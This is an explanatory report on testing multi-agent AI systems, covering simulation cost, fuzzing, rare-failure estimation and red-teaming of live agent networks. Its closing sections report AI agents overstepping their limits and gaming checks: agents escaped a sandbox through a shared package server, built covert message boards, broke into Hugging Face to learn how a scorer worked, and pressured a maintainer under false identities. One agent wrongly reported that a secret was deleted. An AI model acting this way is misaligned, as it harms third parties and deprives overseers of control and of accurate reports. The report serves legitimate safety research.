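Comparison with the silent team isolates the effect of messages, which depended on the environment. Without messages, the researchers' agents achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, the silent Opus 5 team succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the talking team.

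Unlike the team's agents, the coordinator has all the information and serves all the users. The clinic scenarios partly separate the effects of these two differences by giving an agent all the facts about a patient in one call or scattering them over several. With Sonnet 5, the coordinator's lead was 15 points when the facts were scattered but less than 4 when they were together, so missing information seems to explain most of the gap. With Opus 5, the lead was 14 points when the facts were scattered and 12 when they were together. Its agents often had the facts but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

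In larger teams, the researchers' agents were also more likely to do nothing at all. The share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

In the personal assistant environment, the trace showed that agents often placed the order before reading their messages, a failure not visible from the messages alone. The ordering agent had been sent the user's request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%.

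Paliskara and colleagues tested remedies by rerunning failed episodes, and included a control that changed nothing. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 45.5% of the control reruns, because their behaviour varies randomly between runs. When only a team leader could place the order, they honoured it in 47.4%. Without the control, this remedy would have seemed to repair almost half of the failures. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the rate was 73.1%, a real improvement over the control.

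In the clinic experiment, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, a single agent, succeeded 84.3% of the time, but it did not have the new instructions. The instructions therefore helped the team, but the experiment does not show that the team is now better organised than a single agent.

### From 25 agents to a million

Smallville, a well-known simulated town from 2023, had 25 agents. Project Sid reached up to 1,000 and AgentSociety more than 10,000, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a million users of a social network on 24 graphics processors in less than a week.

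The simulation reached a million agents partly by using a small model, Llama 3 8B, and partly by having most agents do very little. The run had 60 steps, and an ordinary user had a 1% chance of being active in each, so an agent took 0.6 turns on average and had about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of never acting. A million agents therefore took only about 600,000 turns. This kind of simulation can be used to study how a false story spreads through a large audience, but not what happens when a million agents each work for a day.

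*Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), which simulates a financial market, saves model calls by having the agents in a cohort share one interpretation of the day's news. It makes 90 calls however many agents there are, whereas the alternatives needed 119 times as many with 500 agents. Its results were also more accurate. However, agents that share an interpretation also share its mistakes, so a tester couldn't use this design to measure how often independent agents make the same error.

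*GenWorld* (2026) simulates a city of 200,000 residents who each make a decision every 15 minutes. Calling a model for each decision would take about 19 million calls per simulated day, or 111 days of computing if the calls ran one after another at half a second each. The platform instead prepares a table of likely decisions in advance, which a computer can consult 19 million times in about ten seconds. Residents who follow a table can't read an unexpected message, so this method removes the language that made simulation worthwhile. *ScaleSim* (2026) keeps the model calls and manages memory better by using the fact that few agents are active at any moment. It is up to 1.74 times as fast as ordinary software, a much smaller gain than *GenWorld*'s.

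Some patterns appear only with large numbers of agents. Yang and colleagues posted false statements and gave some of them an initial like or dislike. With 100 agents, this did not change how strongly the comments disagreed with the posts. With 10,000 agents, comments on the disliked posts disagreed clearly more. But the refund race needs only three agents, so the tester should choose a group size that suits the pattern being tested and spend the rest of the budget on more runs or more realistic agents.

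### What a simulation costs

A rough estimate of the cost is

runs × agents × model calls per agent × tokens per call × price per token.

Token prices vary widely between models and change often, so these estimates assume $1 per million tokens and scale in proportion to the real price. If three refund agents each make 10 calls of 5,000 tokens, a run uses 150,000 tokens, and a thousand runs cost $150. If twenty agents each make 200 calls of 20,000 tokens, a run uses 80 million tokens, and a thousand runs cost $80,000.

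Longer runs cost more than this suggests, because agents usually reread their history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, 100 steps require the model to process

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000

tokens rather than 100,000. Many providers charge less for text that the model has just processed, which softens the increase. Messages also multiply. If every agent sends one message per round to all the others, three agents have 6 messages to read and twenty have 380.

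Published experiments are expensive. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens to run the Opus 5 team once through 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios, an average of 46 million per run. At $1 per million tokens, that is $3,400 for one pass and $68,000 for 20 runs of each scenario. Estimating a 5% failure rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 runs, which would cost $84,000 for a single scenario at the same price. Replacing some agents with scripts or a cheaper model reduces the cost, but the tester then has to check that the failure doesn't depend on the model.

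### Whether the results carry over

An agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would in deployment. One of the principles behind Roytburg and Ippolito's simulator is unawareness, which means that agents should not know they are part of an experiment. This is hard to guarantee, since a refund agent might notice that its customers all write in the same style or that its inbox has no history. The tester can search the agents' reasoning for remarks about tests and compare failure rates between runs with and without them, although an agent may suspect a test without writing this down. The tester can also mix simulated traces with real ones and ask a separate model to tell them apart. If it can, the deployed agents may be able to as well.

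Simulated people are a second weakness. In the social network experiments, Roytburg and Ippolito could identify an agent's model from its wording 92% of the time, but its persona only 33%. Twenty simulated customers with different personas may therefore behave alike if they all run on the same model. Simulated users can also react differently from real ones. Yang and colleagues found that when a comment started with a dislike, their agents tended to add more dislikes, whereas people were more likely to push the score back up.

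Averages can hide such differences. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. Cooperation varied widely across the nine models they tried, so they continued with the one closest to the human average. On a regular grid, its agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. But people varied much more as individuals, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points compared with 7 for the agents. The agents also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of them with players that chose at random brought some of the statistics closer to the human data but did not correct the agents' decision rules. A simulation can therefore match the overall result without reproducing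 how people decide, and its predictions may fail once conditions change.

This matters less when the real participants are also AI agents, because the tester can run the same models that the operator deploys. The tester then has to imitate only the human customers, and can replay their real messages where privacy rules allow. The results still apply only to the models tested. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and even among those, the gap between team and single agent varied considerably.

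### Changes with a predictable effect

Nobody knows the true failure rate of a deployment that doesn't exist yet, so the tester can't simply compare the simulation's answer with the right one. A metamorphic test gets round this by changing the set-up in a way that should have a known effect on the result. For the refund agents without a lock, these changes would work:

| Change to the set-up | Expected effect on violations of the cap |
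|---|---|
| Swap the names of two agents with the same model and instructions | No change in the rate |
| Double every amount, including the cap | No change in the rate |
| Shorten the time between reading the ledger and issuing a credit | Fewer violations |
| Have the ledger reject any credit that would exceed the cap | No violations |

The last test needs the fewest runs, because a single violation proves that something is wrong. The first two, like the swap tests described earlier, need enough runs to compare two rates. The ICSE keynote on Facebook's WW also recommended metamorphic testing for this kind of work.

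When a test fails, either the simulator has a fault or the agents are reacting to something that should not matter. The second happened in the experiment with numbers in prompts. Giving all nine agents the same arbitrary number should make no difference, but groups running on Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs with the number and 6.00 without it.

To find out which explanation is right, the tester can replace the language models with short scripts that follow the formal model exactly. The scripts can't react to names or irrelevant numbers, so if the test still fails, the fault is in the simulator. The tester can also use the scripts to check the simulator against a known rate. With three unlocked agents and a random order of steps, about 580 to 640 of 1,000 runs should break the cap. A count well outside that range means the simulator is mishandling the ledger or the order of events, which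 the tester should fix before paying for runs with real agents.

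## Finding rare failures and estimating their frequency

To find a failure, a tester can run the agents under any conditions that could occur in deployment, however unlikely, because one trace is enough to show that the agents can break the refund cap. Estimating how often they break it is harder because the tester also needs to know how likely those conditions are. If the agents break the cap in half of the runs in a search for failures, they might still do so every day in deployment or only once in a century.

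### Searching for untested behaviour

Fuzzing means running a program many times on randomly altered inputs and watching for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzing also tracks which parts of the program, usually lines or branches of code, the tests have reached, and builds new tests from those that reached new parts. Tracking code this way works poorly for agents, because the same few lines send every prompt to the language model, whatever the model then does.

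Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, defined coverage by the agents' behaviour instead. Their tool works as follows:

1. A language model reads the application's code and prompts, along with the rules of the framework it runs on. It then writes a specification of what each agent should produce, which tools it should call, in what order the agents may act, and how the run should end.
2. The language model also lists the behaviours that the tests should reach. Coverage within agents is the share of listed behaviours that individual agents have shown, including anomalies such as looping after the job is done. Coverage between agents is the share of permitted orders of action that have occurred.
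3. FLARE starts with a varied set of user requests. It picks one and alters the set-up, for example by giving one agent a different model or more randomness, or by changing the agents' starting order where the application allows this. It doesn't alter the request itself, because that would change what counts as a correct result.
4. If the altered test raises either kind of coverage, FLARE becomes more likely to pick the same request and the same kind of alteration again. Otherwise, it becomes less likely to.
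5. When the time is up, one language-model judge compares the logs with the specification and reports violations. Another reviews the reports, and the two continue until they agree or reach a limit.

One of the tested applications makes short videos. A script writer goes first, then a voice actor and a graphic designer, and finally a director, who assembles the video and ends the run. But a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so after making the video the director could not announce that the work was finished, and the run looped.

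Hui and colleagues ran FLARE on 16 small open-source applications. It reached 96.9% coverage between agents, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing fuzzing tools. Coverage within agents was about 91%, compared with 90.1% for the best of the three. FLARE reported 56 previously unknown failures and 5 crashes. The other tools each found between two and six crashes but none of the 56 failures.

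### What coverage leaves out

This comparison doesn't show that coverage guidance was responsible for finding the 56 failures. The existing tools detect only crashes, so they would have missed the other failures even if their tests had triggered them. Running FLARE's judges on those tools' logs would have shown how much the search itself contributed.

FLARE's results also give little reason to think that coverage predicts harm. The tests reached every permitted order of action in 15 of the 16 applications, yet the number of failures in each of these, not counting crashes, ranged from zero to eight. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in FLARE, coverage between agents fell to 90.6%, but the number of failures rose to 67. They attribute the increase to better analysis of the logs. Properly testing the measure would require running many sets of tests on one application,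 each with the same number of runs but different coverage, and having people confirm the failures.

Full coverage can miss a race, as with the refund agents. Three agents can take turns in six orders. If coverage counts only those orders, six runs, one for each, give 100% coverage without two agents ever working at the same time. To detect the race, the tester has to count the orders in which the agents' individual reads and credits can happen.

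In 41 of the 56 failures, a single agent did its task wrongly or misused a tool, so most were not interaction failures. One agent, for example, analysed property listings in Milan after being told to analyse Rome. The other 15 concerned the order in which agents acted or the way the run ended, and some of those happened because the limit on the number of rounds was too low. Hui and colleagues checked the specifications by hand and found 61 of 64 parts correct, but they don't describe checking the failures this way. Because both judges ran on the same model, the second may have repeated some of the first one's mistakes.

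FLARE chooses its tests to reach new behaviour, not to match what happens in deployment. The share of tests that fail is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in deployment, even if every reported failure is real.

### How often the refund cap breaks

Suppose that every account makes three refund requests a day at independent random times, and that an agent takes one second between reading the ledger and issuing a credit. The cap then breaks if the last two requests are less than a second apart. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the formula used earlier for 20-second delays gives a probability of

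1 − (1 − 1/86,400)³ ≈ 0.0000347,

or about 3.5 in 100,000 account-days, where an account-day is one account on one day. To see where the cube comes from, consider the wait from midnight to the first request. It exceeds one second only if all three requests come later than that, which has probability (1 − 1/86,400)³. By symmetry, the gap between the last two requests is just as likely to exceed one second.

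A company with 100,000 such accounts would see about 3.5 failures a day. But a test of 1,000 simulated account-days would have only about a 3.4% chance of producing one.

The cap breaks on about 4.9% of account-days on which customers send all three requests within the same minute. If one account-day in a thousand has such a burst, the overall rate more than doubles, to about 8.4 in 100,000. No sampling method can correct for leaving out these bursts.

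### When every run passes

If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n ≈ 3/p, which is called the rule of three. For the refund agents, this gives 3/0.0000347, or about 86,400 simulated account-days. At the 15 cents per run estimated earlier, these would cost about $13,000 and might produce only one failure. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p runs, which is 2.9 million runs, or $430,000.

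The rule of three also works in reverse. If n runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand clean runs only show that the rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 300 failures a day across 100,000 accounts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. By this rule, it takes 300,000 clean runs to establish 99.999%.

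Few teams run enough attempts to measure a rare failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained the model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information. In a typical set of 2,000 attempts, neither the trained model nor the original made an insecure comparison. This puts both failure rates below 0.15% but doesn't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it did.

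The rule of three assumes that the oracle catches every failure. If a language-model judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Importance sampling

Calls to a language model cost money, but drawing three random times costs almost nothing. The tester can therefore draw the request times first, discard every day on which the last two requests are more than two seconds apart, and run the agents only on the remaining days. About half of these runs will break the cap. The probability of such a day is 1 − (1 − 2/86,400)³, or about 1 in 14,400, so the estimated failure rate is

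0.5 × 1/14,400 ≈ 3.5 in 100,000.

With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision by simulating ordinary days would take about 29 million runs.

This is a simple case of importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Each failing run counts not as one failure but as a weight:

weight = probability of the run in deployment / probability of the run in the steered simulation

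The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. In the refund example, steering makes every selected day 14,400 times as likely as before, so each failure has a weight of 1/14,400.

The method underestimates the failure rate if the steering leaves out some of the ways to fail. Suppose the second agent takes a minute instead of a second to issue its credit in 1% of cases. In those cases, the cap breaks even when the last two requests are 30 seconds apart, which raises the true rate to 5.5 in 100,000. But the tester has discarded all days with a gap of more than two seconds, so the estimate stays at 3.5 in 100,000. More runs of the same kind would make the tester more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

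Including some ordinary days, say in half of the 1,000 runs, makes the estimate correct on average. However, there is only about a 1% chance that any of these 500 runs includes one of the missing failures. If one does, its weight is 2, and the estimate jumps to about 37 times the true rate. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate is still too low. The tester needs to steer towards slow agents as well as short gaps, and so has to know, or find out, that slow agents matter. Fuzzing can help, because a search for varied failures may reveal causes to steer towards.

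### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For the original refund example, where every agent takes one second, the steps can be successively shorter gaps between the last two requests:

| Step | Probability, given the previous step | Expected number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is under an hour | 0.12 | 120 |
| The gap is under a minute | 0.0174 | 17 |
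| The gap is under a second | 0.0167 | 17 |

The product is again about 3.5 in 100,000. The tester starts with 1,000 simulated days and keeps the 120 or so with a gap under an hour. The tester then copies these until there are 1,000 again and randomly moves the request times in each copy, undoing any move that makes the gap longer than an hour. About 17 of the new days will have a gap under a minute, and the tester repeats the process with those.

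Splitting can be simpler when a step describes how far a run has got, such as "two agents are about to act on old readings". The tester can then save the whole system at that step and continue from there many times, and the randomness of the models will make the copies diverge. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes two ways to organise this, Fixed Effort and RESTART. Fixed Effort starts each stage from the runs that reached the next level. RESTART splits runs as they advance and merges the copies if they fall back.

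If the three stages were independent, the 3,000 runs in the refund example would give a standard error of about 35%, which direct simulation would need about 235,000 runs to match. The error from splitting would actually be larger, because the 1,000 days in the last stage all descend from about 17 earlier ones and resemble one another. Smaller steps would reduce the error. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give one in ten as the usual probability for each step. They calculate that for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, splitting needs about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for direct sampling.

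The result also depends on how the tester measures closeness to failure. The gap between requests is a poor measure if some agents take a minute, because a run with a slow agent and a 30-second gap has already failed, while one with a fast agent and a two-second gap has not. A better measure is the time from the second credit to the third reading, which accounts for both the gap and the delay. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) addresses this problem in formal models. It notes that some earlier methods are ineffective when a failure is rare because of its timing, and derives a measure that includes the current values of the model's timers.

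### Estimating rare outputs of language models

The tester can steer the request times because the simulator generates them. Other failures depend on what a model writes, for example when an agent reads a total of $200 and issues another credit anyway. Several methods published in 2026 make such outputs more common by changing the model itself:

- Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then weight the answers by importance sampling.
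- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model until the rare output becomes common, with a penalty for straying too far from the original, and also use importance sampling.
- Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the model's output probabilities with those of a less safe variant and extrapolate from the mixtures to the original.
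- Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training and push it in the opposite direction until failures are common. They measure the failure rate at one such point, calculate how fast it is changing, and extrapolate back to the trained model.

Wang and colleagues use splitting instead. They measure how close a failure is by comparing the internal state of a safety model, Llama Guard, with its state during known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

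| Method | What the tests measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers from five small open models | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Harmful behaviour of Qwen 3 4B | 30 times fewer runs |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code from Qwen3-8B | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Yang and colleagues | Particular words in text from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Over 800 times less computing for events rarer than 1 in 10 million |
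| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreaks in a population of mostly harmless users | Average error of 2.6% |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the events and their rarity differ. Yang and colleagues studied the appearance of particular words because they could calculate the true probabilities independently, even for events as rare as one in a billion. However, a word appearing in a text is much simpler than most harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues' comparison figures were uncertain by about 28%, so their data can't confirm an error as small as 2.6%.

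Retraining a model also takes a fixed amount of computing, so it saves computing overall only when the event is very rare. Yang and colleagues' method used about 59 times as much computing as direct sampling for a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, but 1/35 as much for one with a probability of about one in 800,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues found the same problem that arose with the slow refund agent. In some programming tasks, the model could fail in several ways, and the failures that steering made common were not the ones that occurred in normal use. In one task, importance sampling estimated the failure rate at about 1% of the measured rate. In another, a single heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation gave estimates of 1.31 and 0.86 times the measured rate in these two tasks, but after one more training step, its estimate for the second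 task was one-eighth of the measured rate. Extrapolation was also less accurate than importance sampling in most tasks where the steered model reproduced nearly all the failures that occurred in normal use.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses a method that extrapolates from the highest failure scores on a fixed set of test questions to predict failures in a much larger deployment. The method typically predicts too many failures, which is safer than predicting too few, but this safety margin shrinks if the test set misses a rare type of input that causes many failures.

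Other methods can fail to find the event at all. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result so as to favour unusual texts. When Yang and colleagues tried this on events with known probabilities, it worked for moderately rare ones but produced no examples of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that importance sampling can also give an estimate of zero when its search for triggering inputs fails. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the internal activations of very small models, which avoids many of these zeros. The main method they compare it with tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, but it scored better when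 they penalised underestimates heavily, so a company deciding whether a deployment is safe might reasonably prefer it.

### From one model to interacting agents

Neither these five studies nor those by Dorman and Parulekar tested their estimates on interacting agents. FLARE ran on teams of agents, but it finds failures and doesn't estimate their frequency.

Importance sampling gets harder as runs get longer. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every token the steered models wrote. If steering makes each token just 1% more likely than before, the weight of a 1,000-token run is about 1/21,000. Small differences between runs can therefore produce very large differences in weight, and a few runs may determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a simulated user but tested only single questions.

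In a group, agents also write inputs for each other. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A failure rate estimated for one wording of a handoff message may therefore be of little use if the sending agent words the message differently next time.

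A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by steering only what the simulator controls, such as request times, tool failures or delays. The models then run unchanged, and the tester can calculate the weights exactly without access to the models' internal activations or output probabilities. This suits the refund race, which depends mainly on timing. Splitting also works with unmodified models if the tester can save and restore everything that affects the run, including the agents' memories, the ledger and any pending messages. That is usually possible in a sandbox, but not when an agent is talking to another company's live system.

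### Many agents do not mean many independent trials

A run with 100 agents seems to give 100 chances to see an agent fail, so 1,000 runs would give 100,000 trials. But agents in the same run share messages, data and often a model, so they tend to fail together. If the failures of any two agents in a run have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is

(1,000 × 100) / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 9,200.

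The 100,000 results thus estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 9,200 independent trials would. For rare failures, a correlation of 0.1 means that when one agent fails, each of the others in the same run has about a 10% chance of failing too. On average, about ten other agents fail alongside each failing agent, and these add little information about how often failures start.

If none of the 100,000 agent trials fails, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 0.003%. With 9,200 effective trials, the limit is roughly 0.03%, about ten times higher. Adding agents to each run doesn't solve this, because 1,000 runs with this correlation can't provide more information than 10,000 independent trials. Doubling the number of runs and halving the number of agents in each gives about 17,000 effective trials, provided that the correlation stays the same and the failure doesn't need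 a larger group.

For a property of the whole group, such as the refund cap, each run counts as one trial, however many agents take part. Runs can also be correlated. If 1,000 runs reuse 20 simulated customers, each customer appears in 50 runs, and a correlation of 0.1 between runs that share a customer reduces the effective sample size to about 170.

Correlation also makes failures of the whole group more likely. Suppose each of three checkers wrongly approves 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of bad answers get past all three checkers, but this rises to 20% if the same answers fool all of them.

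Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, measured a milder version of this effect in a chatbot that was supposed to keep a password secret. Six language-model checkers voted on each answer, and the chatbot wrote a new one if too few approved. An estimate that treated all bad answers as equally convincing predicted that 2.2% of approved answers would reveal the password, but 3.2% did. The same method was more accurate on a maths problem, where it predicted a failure rate of 15.5% and the actual rate was 15.6%. A more careful estimate, which measured the approval rate of each sampled answer separately, gave 4.2% for the password task and 17.2% for the maths problem. Both figures were too high, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate failures than to underestimate them.

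## Testing and watching live networks of agents

A simulated agent usually starts with a short history and deals with other agents that the tester chose. In deployment, agents build up memories and reputations over weeks, and they meet outside agents whose owners can change them at any time. Testers therefore also study live networks, either by attacking them or by watching them in normal use.

These histories are hard to reproduce. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, and files where they could store memories and rewrite their own instructions. The project's *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 707 file edits by three of the agents in 22 days. To repeat a failure from the last day, a tester would need all those files and the memories of everyone the agents had dealt with.

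### Attacking a network of over 100 agents

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes such an exercise on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on one of several models, from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and it could then post in a public forum, send private messages, trade goods or make payments. Agents voted on each other's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The agents had been talking and forming relationships for weeks before the attacks.

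The researchers found four kinds of failure in the network:

| Failure | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Sent one agent a message asking it to disclose private data and pass the request on | The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all six disclosed data |
| Amplification | Got one agent to accuse another falsely, and nudged a few others to support the claim | 299 comments from 42 agents, some with invented evidence |
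| Trust capture | Contacted agents from three accounts that vouched for one another | Many agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own instructions |
| Invisibility | Gave one agent a pretext for questioning another | Medical and other personal details reached the attacker, who never contacted the target |

The forwarded message returned to the first agent after six steps and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. By then they had made over 100 model calls at their users' expense.

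Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these failures. That is true of tests with one agent, but a sandbox with six agents could probably have reproduced the forwarded message, which needed only private data, a directory of agents and a way to send messages. The false accusation is a better argument for live testing, because it spread through votes and reputations that had built up over weeks. Its 299 comments exaggerate how widely it spread, because the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each.

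Some agents resisted the attacks. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its user's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research concludes that the privacy norm spread through the network. This is plausible, but the researchers report no comparison group. They could have hidden the post from half the agents and tried the same attack on both halves. The change in behavior also means that a live test can alter the network it measures, so the order of the attacks may affect the results.

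### Twenty researchers against six agents

Shapira and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to try to break their agents over two weeks in February 2026, and documented eleven cases. In one, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. In another, an agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had told it. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the server. In a third, the agent's response depended on the channel's history. It noticed the deception when an attacker adopted its owner's display name in a channel where it was already suspicious, but in a new private channel it accepted the same name and deleted its memory files.

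Most of these cases concern a person and a single agent. In the clearest interaction between agents, a researcher told two of them to keep responding to each other's messages. An earlier version of the study, in a copy posted by OwnYourAI, says that the exchange lasted at least nine days. The current version says that it lasted about an hour, until the agents ended the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The shorter figure is probably correct, because the project has been checking its paper against the logs and collecting corrections on a page called *Suggestions*.

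The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Like fuzzing, red-teaming shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate rates. They could change their approach whenever an attack failed, and they published selected cases rather than the results of every attempt, so readers can't tell an attack that worked once in two attempts from one that worked once in fifty. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions and let many people use them, against the advice of the software's developers.

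### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave each agent a separate task in a sandbox without internet access, and left out some of the safeguards that its products use. The agents did share one service, a server from which they could install software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned this server into a message board, used flaws in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do any of this. These are the main events, with some details from a technical report by OpenAI (2026):

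| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices this and the message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents makes the server unavailable, and OpenAI takes it offline |
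| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

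The agents worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. This figure doesn't measure how strongly the board would influence an ordinary agent, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat (Anderson, 2026, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). Some of those that found it refused to take part.

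### Which test could have shown the pattern

Listing the links between agents would have been the easiest test. Every agent could write to the package server and read from it, so the server connected them even though their tasks were separate. A tester could have stated the property "no agent reads anything that another agent has written", and a formal model would have shown a violation in two steps, a write and a read. In May, the agents could do this without a security flaw because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server. By July, OpenAI had removed those credentials from new runs, but the agents found a way to leave messages without them. A model that assumed the new restrictions worked would have shown no violation, so the tester would also have had to search the live server for anything that didn't belong there.

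A test with one agent could have shown the beginning of the pattern, since on 8 May a single agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the server. But such a test can't show whether other agents will find a note and answer it, and a test with a small group might not either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. At that rate, a group of ten would include fewer than one board user on average. A realistic simulation would have needed many agents running in parallel for a long time, some of them on impossible tasks.

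OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But agents built a second board about a day after the tests resumed, so the pattern was not rare under the conditions OpenAI had created. The two boards are not independent evidence, because the model mainly responsible for the second had trained while the first was in use.

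Monitoring could also have caught the pattern. OpenAI has software that searches its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Better detection would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the tests had continued both times staff noticed the message board, in late May and on 27 June.

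It remains unclear how the behaviour developed. OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams led them to look for unofficial channels. Wijk and colleagues could not check this, because they spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems.

### Messages left for later test runs

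Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst episode, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

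One agent also posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and agents in later runs found and used them.

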